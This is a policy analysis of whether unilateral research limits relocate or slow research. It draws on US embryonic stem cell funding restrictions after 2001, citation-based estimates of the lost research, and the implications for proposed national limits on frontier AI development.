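# Do unilateral limits on AI research relocate the work or slow it? Evidence from embryonic stem cell policy

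## What the United States restricted in 2001, and why the case bears on AI

When one country restricts a line of scientific research and others do not, the research may slow down, move abroad, change form, or continue at home with other funding. The question of which to expect has become pressing in artificial intelligence, where a common objection to any national limit is that a country acting alone will only send the work elsewhere.

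Lawmakers and an AI executive have now proposed such limits for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the research that produces them. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills in the United States and Britain that would outlaw superintelligent AI, which roughly means systems that outperform people at nearly every mental task. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who are behind the American bill, also want to pause advanced AI development until federal safeguards exist. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has proposed separate legislation to slow development, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

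Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, argued in September 2026 that the United States cannot have an AI moratorium without losing its edge to China (Reuters, cited in Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). The think tank Brookings raised the same worry in the title of a discussion that month, *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026). Some people who favor regulation are also wary of acting alone. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told the Senate in 2023 that the country needs an AI agency, and he thinks a temporary pause may be necessary. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) rejects a "permanent, unilateral ban."

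Johnson worries that China could overtake the United States, which could happen without any American researchers or money moving there. Relocation is the stronger claim that a limit at home causes more work abroad. If it is true, the restricting country loses research and the world gets little or no delay. One can check this claim against cases where a country restricted research by itself. The best-measured case is human embryonic stem cell research in the United States after 2001.

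### The cells and the quarrel over them

Human embryonic stem cells (hESCs) come from human embryos a few days old. They can multiply indefinitely and become any of the body's more than 200 cell types. Ordinary cells, such as heart cells, can do neither. Adult stem cells, such as those in bone marrow, renew themselves but normally produce only the cell types of the tissue they came from.

Researchers obtain hESCs by a procedure called derivation. They usually start with an embryo left over from in vitro fertilization (IVF), in which doctors join egg and sperm outside the body and tend to produce more embryos than they implant. At about five days, the embryo is a hollow ball containing a small clump of cells called the inner cell mass. The researchers remove that clump, which destroys the embryo, and try to grow the cells in a dish. In the early years they grew them on a bed of mouse "feeder"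 cells, which secrete a substance that keeps stem cells from maturing into nerve or muscle. If the cells keep growing, they form a cell line, a population from one source that the laboratory can split into batches and ship to others. The American compromise of 2001 depended on the fact that a line derived by destroying one embryo can serve many laboratories for years.

James Thomson's group at the University of Wisconsin first isolated human embryonic stem cells (hESCs) in 1998. Biologists had worked with the mouse equivalent since 1981, and Thomson had already isolated the cells from monkeys. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012), the main economic study of what followed, reports that the human result still surprised many scientists. Biologists wanted the cells for studying early human development and for testing drugs on human tissue in a dish. The public heard mostly about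 replacement cells and tissue, such as dopamine-producing neurons for Parkinson's patients, insulin-producing cells for diabetics and heart muscle after a heart attack. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2001) mentioned diseases afflicting some 128 million Americans, but also acknowledged that embryonic cells, unlike adult ones, had not yet produced any therapies.

Supporters and critics of the research disagreed mainly about the moral status of the embryo. Few on either side disputed that the cells might be useful. Many supporters considered the embryo a clump of cells, morally no different from other tissue, while many critics considered it a human being at a very early stage, with at least a right not to be killed for research. They also disagreed about using embryos that would perish anyway. In *Stem Cell Research Federal Research Funding and Oversight* (2009), the Congressional Research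 Service, which advises Congress, cites a survey that found nearly 400,000 frozen embryos in American clinics. Patients had set aside only about 11,000 of these for research, enough for perhaps 275 cell lines at best. Supporters argued that it was better to learn from an embryo than to discard it. Critics replied that an embryo's approaching death did not justify using it as raw material.

### What federal law did

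Congress had decided part of the federal funding question before anyone had derived hESCs. In 1994 an expert panel advised the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal medical research agency, that the government should fund research on leftover IVF embryos. The panel also approved creating embryos for research. President Clinton immediately rejected creating embryos, and the new Republican Congress rejected both proposals, according to Kearl's *Dickey-Wicker Amendment, 1996*. Congress did so through a rider (a clause attached to a spending bill) named after Representatives Jay Dickey and Roger Wicker.

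The Dickey-Wicker amendment bars the use of the health department's appropriation to create human embryos for research, or for research in which embryos are "destroyed, discarded, or knowingly subjected to risk of injury or death" beyond what federal rules allow for fetuses in the womb. The amendment is a rider, so it lasts only as long as the spending law that carries it, but Congress has kept renewing it. ERLC's *FY2026 Appropriations Section by Section* (2025), a checklist from the Southern Baptists' policy arm, lists it in both the House and Senate bills for fiscal 2026.

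The amendment does not apply to research done without federal funding. Geron, a California biotechnology company, funded Thomson's work in 1998. In January 1999, Harriet Rabb, the health department's chief lawyer, concluded that a federal grant may pay for experiments on stem cells even if a company paid for the destruction of the embryo they came from. She reasoned that the amendment covers only embryos, which it defines as organisms, and that a stem cell cannot develop into an organism, even inside a uterus.

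The NIH wrote guidelines on that basis and published them in August 2000. They allowed federal grants for research on any line that others had derived from surplus IVF embryos without federal money, but the NIH never awarded a grant under them. By April 2001 scientists had submitted only three applications and withdrawn one of them, apparently because they doubted that the new president, George W. Bush, would allow the funding. That month his administration postponed the review committee's first meeting.

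In his *Address to the Nation on Stem Cell Research* on August 9, 2001, Bush (2001) allowed federal money for research on lines that already existed, "where the life and death decision has already been made," but not on lines from embryos destroyed later. Under NIH's *Notice of Criteria for Federal Funding of Research* (2001), a line qualified only if someone had begun deriving it, by removing the inner cell mass, before the announcement at 9:00 p.m. Eastern time. The embryo also had to be one that a fertility patient no longer needed, and the donors had to have given informed consent without financial inducement. Grant applicants had to name a line from a new NIH registry.

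The odd-looking cutoff follows from Bush's reasoning that federal money for future lines would give people a reason to destroy more embryos. He allowed funding for existing lines because the embryos used to make them had already been destroyed.

Bush's decision loosened federal policy compared with past practice, because the government had never funded hESC research before 2001, but it was a restriction compared with the Clinton guidelines. A line that a private laboratory derived in 2003, for example, would have qualified under those guidelines but not under Bush's. Furman and colleagues acknowledge that the policy can be read as targeted support or as a limit relative to the rest of the world. Most of the argument about its effects relies on the second reading, which seems fair because scientists in 2000 had good reason to expect the Clinton guidelines to take effect, and researchers in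 several other countries faced no such cutoff.

The rule was also tighter in practice than it sounded. Bush spoke of more than 60 existing lines. Johnson (2001), in *Stem Cell Research*, pointed out the next day that an NIH report from June had counted about 30, even including lines from fetal tissue. The registry eventually listed 78 eligible lines, but by 2007 laboratories could order only 21 of them. Some of the others had failed to grow, and scientific, regulatory or legal obstacles held up the rest. Of the 78, 51 belonged to providers outside the United States, in Sweden, India, Australia, South Korea and Israel. Eligibility depended on when a line was created, regardless of where, so an American laboratory could spend a federal grant on research with an old Swedish line but not with a new American one.

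### Why "ban" is the wrong word

Neither Dickey-Wicker nor the Bush policy made any experiment illegal or restricted private, state or local money. Immediately after Bush's speech, a company could still derive new lines, and so could a university with a willing donor, provided it kept that work separate from its federally funded research. When John Kerry ran against Bush in 2004, he accused him of "a far-reaching ban on stem cell research," and many journalists also called the policy a ban. *The Stem Cell Debates*, a report from *The New Atlantis*, a journal that is itself critical of embryo research, puts this first on a list of ten misrepresentations, and it is right about the law.

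The federal government also funded hESC research, and the NIH announced its first spending in February 2002. Annual spending rose from $24 million in fiscal 2004 to $88 million in fiscal 2008, though the agency changed its accounting from 2007 on, which may explain some of the increase. The New Atlantis puts the total under Bush at $294 million.

The bioethicist Arthur Caplan has defended calling the policy a "ban" because it forbade federal spending on newer lines. He is partly right. A university biologist who depended on NIH grants and could find no other sponsor would stop working on new lines, even though the work was legal. But the word obscures what matters most for relocation, which is that biologists could look for another sponsor without leaving the country. That would not have helped them under a ban on the research itself.

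This report therefore distinguishes three instruments. A *funding limit* withholds public money from a kind of research but leaves it legal. *Licensing* forbids an activity unless a regulator permits it case by case, regardless of who funds it. Britain regulates embryo research this way. A *criminal ban* forbids the activity and punishes people who continue it.

Some American states had their own bans. Louisiana outlaws research on IVF embryos and recognizes embryos as "juridical persons," but Furman and colleagues observe that such bans generally appeared in states that were already poorly placed to build on Thomson's discovery. The Sanders-Casar bill on AI is also a ban, as described in a post that Marcus reproduces, which mentions prison terms of 20 years. The federal policy of 2001 was a funding limit, the mildest of the three.

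### What makes the case useful, and where it differs

*Regulatory divergence* means that different jurisdictions apply different rules to the same activity, and the rules for hESC research varied widely. According to Furman and colleagues, Israel, Singapore, Sweden and Britain were permissive in the years after 2001, as were China, Japan and South Korea, which were catching up fast. Germany allowed work on existing lines but no derivation. Austria, Ireland and Italy allowed neither. Divergence allows *jurisdiction shopping*, which is choosing where to do or register an activity because the rules there are looser, but it doesn't guarantee that moving is worthwhile. Permissive countries had few laboratories with the skill to derive and maintain the cells, and their funding was small even compared with the modest American sums.

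The 2001 rule is about as good a case as science policy offers for measuring the effect of a unilateral limit. It came as a surprise. If biologists had expected it, they would have changed their plans beforehand, and a comparison of the years before and after would have missed part of the effect. The surprise was not complete, because the uncertainty began with the disputed election of 2000, so Furman and colleagues treat 2001 as a year of transition. Scientists who disliked the rule could turn to permissive countries, few of which changed their own policies sharply at the same time. Researchers who build on a discovery normally cite the article that reported it, so citations to the founding hESC papers show who kept working on these cells and where. Furman and colleagues used these citations to estimate how far American research fell below its expected course.

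The most obvious difference between stem cell research and AI is the source of funding. The federal government is the largest funder of medical research in the United States, and academic hESC laboratories depended on public grants. Bush said scientists believed "rapid progress in this research will come only with Federal funds." Frontier AI is funded privately, by investors and customers, so withholding federal grants would barely affect Anthropic or OpenAI. The Sanders-Casar bill would instead pause and ban the work itself.

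The contrast is not absolute, since private money from Geron paid for the first hESCs. Still, it means that the stem cell record can't directly predict the effect of an AI ban, which could slow research or drive it abroad more than that record suggests. A ban would cover the private funding that the 2001 rule left alone, so it might slow domestic research far more than Bush's policy did. It would also give people determined to continue a stronger reason to leave, because it would remove the easiest way around Bush's policy, which was to stay in the country and find another sponsor.

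## How to tell relocated research from slowed research

Suppose an American biologist wanted to study a cell line derived in 2002. Under the August 2001 policy, no federal grant could pay for the work. She might do the experiment at home with money from a donor, a company or a state. It might go ahead abroad, because she moved or because a laboratory in Israel or Singapore took up the question. She might switch to a substitute, such as mouse embryonic cells or human adult stem cells. Or the experiment might happen years later, or not at all.

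Research has relocated only if it has moved abroad. A funding limit also has less effect when research continues at home with other money, but then the country that set the limit loses no research.

Substitution is harder to classify because it reduces the number of hESC experiments without reducing the total number of stem cell experiments. Which count to use depends on the purpose of the limit. Bush did not want federal money to encourage the destruction of embryos, so from his point of view the policy succeeded when a biologist switched to adult cells. A patient waiting for a treatment would want to know whether the adult cells worked as well.

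### The leakage rate

Let D be the research that a country loses because of a rule, and F the research that other countries gain because of it, both in the same unit, such as papers per year. The leakage rate is L = F/D. The net slowing is D − F, the research the world as a whole loses because of the rule. If a rule leads the home country to publish 40 fewer papers a year and other countries to publish 10 more, L is 0.25 and the net slowing is 30 papers a year.

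D excludes work that continues at home with other funding. If we count only hESC papers, D includes work that switched to a substitute for hESCs, so D − F overstates the loss to biology as a whole.

It is easy to mistake a fall in a country's share of a field for relocation. Suppose the home country and the rest of the world each produce 100 units of research a year, and would have continued to do so without the rule. Here are four possible results:

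| Result | Home | Abroad | Home ÷ abroad | World total | D | F | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work is lost | 60 | 100 | 0.60 | 160 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Work moves | 75 | 125 | 0.60 | 200 | 25 | 25 | 1 |
| Other countries over-respond | 90 | 150 | 0.60 | 240 | 10 | 50 | 5 |
| Other countries decline too | 54 | 90 | 0.60 | 144 | 46 | −10 | −0.22 |

In every row, the home country's share of world research falls from 50 percent to 37.5 percent. World research falls by a fifth if the work is simply lost, and not at all if it moves, so the home country's share alone can't show which happened.

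The last two rows could both plausibly occur. L exceeds 1 if foreign governments see an opportunity and add more research than the restricting country lost. Furman and colleagues report that Britain, Israel and several Asian countries generally increased their commitment to hESC research in the hope of gaining an advantage, though that doesn't show that the American rule caused the increase. L is negative if foreign laboratories do less research because they depend on partners or materials in the restricting country.

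### Where the measure comes from

The leakage rate comes from climate economics. The UN's climate science panel, the IPCC (2007), defines carbon leakage as the rise in carbon dioxide emissions outside the countries that are cutting them, divided by the reduction inside. A carbon tax might move steelmaking abroad. It might also reduce demand for fossil fuels, which would lower their world price and lead other countries to burn more even if no factory moved. Research could also leak without anyone moving, if a foreign laboratory took up a question because its American rivals had dropped it.

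Economists have argued about a related idea, the pollution haven hypothesis, since the debate over the North American Free Trade Agreement in the early 1990s. Critics of the agreement predicted that dirty industry would leave the United States and Canada for Mexico. *Unbundling the Pollution Haven Hypothesis* (Taylor, 2004) distinguishes this hypothesis from the weaker "pollution haven effect," in which tighter regulation reduces a country's exports of dirty goods or increases its imports of them. The effect can be real even if the hypothesis is false, because wages, skills and infrastructure may influence where an industry settles more than regulation does. Similarly, a research limit could push some work abroad without making permissive countries the new center of the field.

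Measured carbon leakage is mostly small. *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* (Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu, 2025) estimated it for 14 manufacturing sectors in 49 countries between 2000 and 2020. The median rate was about 3 percent, but the average was 14 percent because some small open economies and some polluting sectors, such as basic metals, had much higher rates.

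Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, reviewed 25 modeling studies and found a higher average predicted leakage rate of 27 percent, with a range from −8 to 90 percent. When they pooled studies of schemes already in operation, they found no significant effect on international trade, but they found that companies shifted investment away from regulated places. Most of the trade studies covered years when the European Union protected vulnerable industries with free permits, so the lack of a significant trade effect is weaker evidence against relocation than it seems. The investment result suggests that researchers can miss relocation if they look too early, since a new factory or institute takes years to produce anything.

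Research and development (R&D) can be much more mobile than steelmaking. Wilson, in *Beggar Thy Neighbor?* (2009), studied the tax credits that American states offer for company research. He concluded that the credits increase research within a state, but nearly all of the increase comes from other states. Knoll, Riedel and colleagues, in *Cross-border effects of R&D tax incentives* (2021), found much the same inside multinational companies, where gains at one location roughly matched losses at others. Both results imply an L close to 1.

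These companies can shift a budget from one existing laboratory to another, which a university biologist usually can't do. Companies seem to relocate less in response to limits on hiring. NBER's *Restricting Visas for Skilled Workers Leads to Offshoring* (2020) summarizes a study by Britta Glennon of American multinationals that could not get enough H-1B visas, which admit skilled foreign workers. For every position left unfilled, the companies created about 0.3 jobs at foreign affiliates. That is far from one-for-one relocation, though it isn't quite a leakage rate, since a company might also have hired an American for the position.

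### Estimating what would have happened anyway

D and F both depend on what would have happened without the rule, which nobody observes. The table is based on the assumption that research would have stayed at 100 units both at home and abroad. If foreign research was going to grow to 125 units anyway, and the rule cut home research from 100 to 75, the observed figures would match the row where work moves. But F and L would be zero, and the world total of 200 would be 25 units lower than it would have been without the rule.

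Economists have run into this problem with South Asia, which has exported more of some pollution-intensive goods over time. One possible explanation is that dirty industry moved there from rich countries with stricter rules. Saleem and Gozgor (2026), in *Concerns About Green Regulation Pushing Industry to Pollution Havens May Be Overstated*, report that the export pattern weakened when they tested it with industry-level data, and that changes in demand, supply chains and comparative advantage explained at least as much of it as regulation did.

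The usual remedy is *difference-in-differences*, which estimates a policy's effect by comparing the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. Furman and colleagues took 16 core papers on hESCs from an NIH review published in June 2001 and compared them with 51 core papers on RNA interference (RNAi), a method of silencing genes. For each year from 1996 to 2007, they counted the papers that cited each core paper and sorted them by whether the corresponding author worked in the United States.

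Suppose, using invented numbers, that American and foreign papers building on the hESC work were equally numerous before 2001, and that afterwards there were only 60 American papers for every 100 foreign ones. Part of that fall might reflect the growth of science in Asia. Suppose also that in RNAi research, which no rule restricted, the ratio of American to foreign papers fell from 1.00 to 0.80. Without the policy, the hESC ratio would presumably have fallen to 0.80 as well, so only the further drop to 0.60 would be attributed to the policy. Because the method compares percentage changes, we divide 0.60 by 0.80 and get 0.75, which means American research was 25 percent below its expected level relative to foreign research. (In logarithms, the same step is a subtraction.) The actual statistical model does this for all the papers at once. It also adjusts for differences in how many citations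 papers attract and for the tendency of citations to peak a few years after publication.

This handles background trends well, but the result is still a ratio of American to foreign research. A figure of 0.75 could mean that Americans did less, that foreigners did more because of the rule, or both. One could estimate D by comparing American hESC research with American RNAi research, and F by making the same comparison in other countries. But this requires assuming that the two fields would have grown equally fast, not merely that they would have spread across countries in the same way. That is a lot to assume, because the number of papers building on RNAi rose from under 1,000 in 2000 to over 5,000 by 2004, while hESC research grew far more slowly.

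Furman and colleagues estimate that hESC research worldwide was about 7 percent higher relative to RNAi research in 2002 and 2003. But the standard error implies a range from roughly 43 percent lower to twice as high, which is far too wide to tell lost work from relocated work.

### Choosing the comparison field

A good comparison field is unaffected by the policy, resembles the affected field beforehand, and develops afterwards as the affected field would have without the policy. Researchers can't verify the last condition directly, so they check whether the two fields moved together before the policy. In Furman and colleagues' data, the yearly ratios for 1996 to 2000 range from 0.64 to 1.20, where 1 means no difference between the fields, and none differs significantly from 1 at the 5 percent level. These early estimates are so imprecise that the result is only mildly reassuring.

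Research on other stem cells, whether adult or animal, fails the first condition for a comparison, because many laboratories used several kinds of stem cell and biologists who gave up on hESCs could easily switch to another kind. Each switch would lower the hESC count and raise the comparison count, which would exaggerate the damage. If a laboratory instead cut back its whole stem cell program, both counts would fall and the damage would look too small.

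RNAi avoids most of these problems. RNAi and human embryonic stem cells were both 1998 breakthroughs in the same broad area of biology, and scientists in 2001 considered them about equally important. American researchers pioneered both fields, and both spread abroad at similar rates before the policy. The techniques have little in common, and the scientists Furman and colleagues interviewed did not use both in their laboratories.

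The estimate depends heavily on the comparison group. For 2002 and 2003, the estimated ratio is 0.41 with RNAi as the comparison and 0.64 with other stem cell research. American scientists switching from hESC work to other stem cell research can't explain the gap, because that would have made the decline look larger against other stem cell research. Either American work on other stem cells suffered too, or RNAi did unusually well in the United States for unrelated reasons. The second possibility deserves some weight, since about three quarters of the core RNAi papers had American corresponding authors, compared with a third of the core hESC papers. Furman and colleagues also used papers that appeared next to the hESC papers in the same journals as a comparison, which gave 0.54. American research fell behind on every comparison, but the size of the drop is much less certain than it would appear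 from any single estimate.

### What the counts miss

Citation counts cover only published research, and companies and government laboratories can keep their results secret. If a limit pushes work from universities into secretive companies at home, D will look larger than it is. If the work moves to secretive laboratories abroad, F will look too small and relocation will look like slowing. Scientists might also avoid citing the core papers for fear of attracting their funders' attention, which Furman and colleagues raise as a risk to their method.

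The counts are also a poor measure of quality. Mouse feeder cells had contaminated most of the hESC lines that existed before August 2001, which made those lines less useful for therapy, but a paper based on one of them counts as much as a paper based on a better line. The method also misses entirely new approaches whose inventors don't cite the older work, which could include some research on induced pluripotent stem (iPS) cells, adult cells reprogrammed to behave much like embryonic ones.

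Finally, yearly figures can hide whether a field makes up for lost time. If a country's output drops from 100 units a year to 60 for three years and then returns to 100, the yearly gap closes but 120 units of work are still missing. If output instead rises to 140 for the next three years, the six-year total is the same as it would have been without the rule, so D over that period is zero, but the delayed results arrive about three years late. Someone who wanted to prevent the research would conclude that the rule had failed, even though it would have given people about three more years to prepare for those results.

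## What the funding limits did to American research output

Furman and colleagues found that American research fell sharply after 2001 and then partly recovered. Using RNAi as the comparison, they found that American work building on the core hESC papers was 59 percent below its expected level relative to foreign work in 2002 and 2003, and 29 percent below from 2004 to 2007. Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) also used RNAi as a comparison in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*. They counted 1,847 hESC publications through 2010 and concluded that the policy had no significant effect on the total amount of American research.

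If Vakili and colleagues are right, there was little American research to relocate. But the two results conflict less than they seem to, because most of the disagreement comes from which years dominate each count and which papers qualify as hESC research.

### The fall and the recovery

The table shows Furman and colleagues' yearly ratios from 2001 on, where 1 again means no difference from RNAi. The confidence intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

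| Year | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 0.49 | 0.30 to 0.79 |
| 2002 | 0.42 | 0.28 to 0.65 |
| 2003 | 0.40 | 0.30 to 0.53 |
| 2004 | 0.67 | 0.49 to 0.91 |
| 2005 | 0.74 | 0.59 to 0.93 |
| 2006 | 0.66 | 0.48 to 0.90 |
| 2007 | 0.79 | 0.52 to 1.20 |

By 2007 the ratio is no longer statistically different from 1, and Furman and colleagues treat this as the end of a steady rebound. That reading is generous, because the 2007 estimate is only slightly better than the 2005 one, while the standard error nearly doubled. The 2007 figure is therefore consistent with both a full recovery and a gap of almost half. The ratio also never rises above 1, as it would have if American scientists had made up for the papers they didn't write in 2002 and 2003.

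The drop in 2001 came too early for the August rule to have caused much of it. Furman and colleagues assume that a project takes six months to a year to reach publication, so work on most papers from 2001 began before Bush's speech. They attribute the drop to uncertainty after the 2000 election and accept that uncertainty, rather than the rule itself, may also have discouraged research in the following years. If so, the figures partly measure the effect of not knowing what the government would do, and a clear rule might have done less damage.

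The later gap also depends on the comparison field. American research was still 22 percent behind in 2004 to 2007 when measured against papers published alongside the hESC papers in the same journals. It was 5 percent ahead when measured against other stem cell research, but that lead was not statistically significant. The fall in 2002 and 2003 appears in all three comparisons, so it is the more secure finding.

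Output fell by about 33 percent at the top 25 American research universities and by about 46 percent at all other American institutions. The top universities fell behind in 2002 and 2003 and then recovered almost completely, while the others fell behind in 2001 and had not fully recovered by 2007. Furman and colleagues' interviews suggest that universities with easy access to private money were less affected by the rule. The top 25 produced only about 37 percent of the American papers that built on the core work, so their recovery alone could not close the national gap.

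### A count that finds no loss

Vakili and colleagues searched Scopus, a large database of peer-reviewed articles, and compared the hESC publications with about 64,000 on other stem cells from the same years and 13,813 on RNAi. If a paper had authors in several countries, they credited it to each country. They classified 34 countries as "flexible" and 10 as "constrained" according to their hESC policies, and treated the United States separately. The table gives each country's share of publications in percent, from 1999 to 2010 for stem cells and from 1998 to 2010 for RNAi.

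| Country | Policy | hESC | Other stem cells | RNAi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Federal limits | 34 | 29 | 34 |
| United Kingdom | Flexible | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| China | Flexible | 6 | 11 | 13 |
| South Korea | Flexible | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Israel | Flexible | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Singapore | Flexible | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Germany | Constrained | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Sweden | Flexible | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Japan | Constrained | 4 | 9 | 10 |
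| Canada | Flexible | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Australia | Flexible | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Spain | Flexible | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| France | Constrained | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Netherlands | Flexible | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| India | Flexible | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Italy | Constrained | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| All flexible countries | | 54 | 43 | 37 |
| All constrained countries | | 11 | 28 | 25 |

The United States has the same share of hESC research as of RNAi research, and a larger share than it has of other stem cell research, which is 31 percent if counted from 1980. Flexible countries' share of hESC research is 17 percentage points above their share of RNAi research, but most of that difference is accounted for by constrained countries, whose share is 14 points lower. If flexible countries took hESC research from anyone, judging by the table, they took it more from Germany, Japan, France and Italy than from the United States.

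These shares pool twelve years with very different numbers of papers. Only 42 hESC papers, about 2 percent of the total, appeared in the first five years after Thomson's discovery. If Americans had written ten of the papers that foreigners wrote in those years, the American share of the total would have risen by about half a percentage point. Even a severe collapse in 2002 and 2003 therefore wouldn't show up in a pooled share. Vakili and colleagues acknowledge an "early dampening" of American work and say it lasted until state money arrived in 2005. They conclude, in effect, that the loss was too brief and the field too small for it to matter over the decade as a whole.

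### Why the counts disagree

Furman and colleagues and Vakili and colleagues both counted papers, so the use of citations doesn't explain their disagreement. Furman and colleagues used citations only to find the papers that built on earlier hESC work. Vakili and colleagues also tried weighting each paper by the citations it received, and their results barely changed.

A count that didn't rely on citations also found an American lag. Owen-Smith and McCormick (2006), in *An International Gap in Human ES Cell Research*, used a keyword search that returned 1,392 articles, 132 of which reported research that had used or derived hESCs. Of the 108 papers they broke down from 2002 to 2004, American teams wrote 32, foreign teams 53 and international teams 23. They concluded that the United States was "falling behind." But they didn't compare these counts with those in another field, and one country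 can easily publish less than the rest of the world combined without any restriction.

The size of the shortfall also depends little on how joint papers are credited. When Furman and colleagues assigned papers by corresponding author, the shortfall was 59 percent for 2002 and 2003 and 29 percent for the later period. When they counted every paper with any American author as American, it was 52 percent and 27 percent.

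The year a study's data end matters much more. *Identifying Under- and Overperforming Countries in Research* (Levine 2008) compared papers published through 2006 that cited Thomson's 1998 article with those that cited the first RNA interference article. *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields* (Moon and Cho 2014) used keywords to find 993 articles on human embryonic stem cells and reported the American share for separate periods through 2008.

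| Count | Years | US share of hESC (%) | US share of RNAi (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levine | 1998–2006 | 36 | 47 |
| Moon and Cho | 2002–2005 | 30 | 39 |
| Moon and Cho | 2006–2008 | 31 | 34 |
| Vakili and colleagues | to 2010 | 34 | 34 |

The American share of hESC research is similar in every row, while the share of RNAi research falls from 47 to 34 percent. The rows come from different databases and counting rules, but Moon and Cho used the same rules for both of their periods and found the same pattern. Americans dominated RNAi research early on and lost ground as the technique spread, which is the main reason the gap between the fields closed. So although the shares were equal by 2010, the United States may have missed the early lead in hESC research that it had in RNAi.

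Moon and Cho's American share of hESC research was even lower before the policy, at 22 percent in 1998 to 2001, when the American share of RNAi research was 47 percent. This complicates the account because it would suggest that Americans did better after the limits than before them. But the 22 percent represents only 14 American papers, and Owen-Smith and McCormick found just 17 papers worldwide that had used or derived the cells before 2002. The field was so young when Bush announced the policy that counting only experiments on the cells gives almost no baseline for comparison.

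Furman and colleagues avoided this problem by including a broader range of research, which is the other main source of disagreement. Their 16 core papers date on average from 1995, three years before anyone isolated hESCs, so some of the research building on them must have involved other cells.

*Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* (Löser, Kobold and colleagues, 2012) counted only papers that reported experiments on the cells themselves and assigned each to its corresponding author's country. The American share was 41.2 percent in 2002 to 2006 and 41.6 percent in 2007 to 2011. It was 45 percent in 2003 (14 of 31 papers), the worst year in Furman and colleagues' series.

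The difference in definition probably explains about half of the American shortfall Levine found. He also assigned papers to countries by corresponding author, so Löser and colleagues' 41 percent can be compared with his 47 percent for RNAi, which reduces the shortfall from 11 points to 6. The policy may have reduced research related to hESCs more than research on the cells themselves. It does not seem to have kept new American laboratories out of the field. Owen-Smith and McCormick found that 32 of the 74 institutions that published their first hESC paper in 2003 or 2004 were in the United States, close to the American share of all institutions in the field.

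Löser and colleagues also object to RNAi as a comparison. They argue that any competent molecular biology laboratory could take up RNAi, whereas hESC research required scarce cells and people trained to keep them alive. This is a good reason to expect hESC research to grow more slowly, but it doesn't show that the US would have produced a smaller share of it. A difficult technique might stay near its pioneers, who worked in Wisconsin, Israel, Australia and Britain.

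Research on iPS cells needs much the same skills as hESC research and faced few restrictions. Americans wrote 67 percent of iPS papers in 2008 and 49 percent in 2011, when they wrote 41 percent of hESC papers. This suggests Americans might have had a larger share of hESC research without the limits. The evidence is weak, though, because the limits also gave American biologists a reason to switch to iPS cells.

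The early shortfall seems real, at least in the broader body of research that built on the discovery, but the evidence for a lasting shortfall is much weaker. Nobody has shown that the limits reduced the number of experiments Americans did on the cells themselves, but nobody has ruled it out either, because there were so few papers before 2002.

### The loss in derivation

Under the Bush policy, a laboratory could spend federal money on turning an approved hESC line into nerve cells, but not on deriving a new line. Moon and Cho therefore sorted their articles by subject and found 94 on derivation, 618 on differentiation (how stem cells turn into specialized cells) and 180 on medical applications, with some articles in more than one group.

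The American share of derivation papers fell from 25 percent in 1998–2001 to 14 percent in 2002–2005, then rose to 27 percent in 2006–2008. Between the first two periods, the American share rose from 25 to 32 percent for differentiation papers and from 25 to 33 percent for application papers. This is the pattern to expect if scientists followed the rule's incentives.

The 14 percent represents only five American papers, when the American share of all hESC research would have implied about eleven. Moon and Cho calculate a 2 percent probability that so low a count would occur by chance, but a few misclassified papers could change that result. They identified derivation papers with search terms such as "in vitro fertilization" and "nuclear transfer techniques," which could easily pick up papers that reported no new line. Owen-Smith and McCormick, who examined the work each paper described, reported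 a gap in hESC research as a whole and did not trace it to derivation.

The British and Chinese shares of derivation papers each rose by 17 points from 2002 to 2005, as the American share fell. This could reflect relocation, but a fall in one country's share always raises the others' combined share, so the numbers of papers are more informative. Moon and Cho's percentages imply that between 2002–2005 and 2006–2008, British derivation papers increased from six to nine and Chinese ones from six to fifteen, while American ones rose from five to thirty. Foreign laboratories continued to expand after the Americans returned, which suggests that much of their growth would have happened anyway, though it doesn't rule out an early boost from the American absence.

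### Working with foreign partners

An American scientist could also keep working on new lines by collaborating with a laboratory abroad. Furman and colleagues found that papers by purely American teams fell the most. Papers with both American and foreign authors fell in 2001 but showed no effect from the policy afterward. Furman and colleagues suggest that these collaborations gave Americans access to money and materials with fewer conditions.

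Vakili and colleagues found that nearly 30 percent of American hESC publications had a foreign co-author. From 2002 to 2010, American hESC scientists worked with partners in flexible countries 3.9 times as often as with partners in constrained ones, compared with 1.5 times in RNAi and other stem cell research. Germany supplied 8 percent of the Americans' hESC partners but 12 percent of their partners in other stem cell research, and Japan dropped from the top two partner countries to ninth. Vakili and colleagues suggest that collaboration served as a hedge against restrictions at home.

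The 3.9 figure is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because it isn't adjusted for how many potential partners each group of countries had. In the paper's country table, flexible countries produced 54 percent of hESC publications and constrained countries 11 percent, a ratio of 4.9. The same ratio is about 1.5 in other stem cell research and in RNAi. Americans who picked hESC partners at random from published researchers would have worked with flexible countries at least as often as they did. The pattern reflects restrictions in countries like Germany, which left few hESC scientists there to work with, and may have nothing to do with the American rule.

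Moon and Cho offer better evidence, because they compared kinds of research and found that Americans collaborated with foreign scientists most where the federal rule was tightest. About 70 percent of American derivation papers had foreign co-authors, compared with 37 percent of differentiation papers and 23 percent of American RNAi papers. The countries involved in the derivation papers were also slightly more permissive on average.

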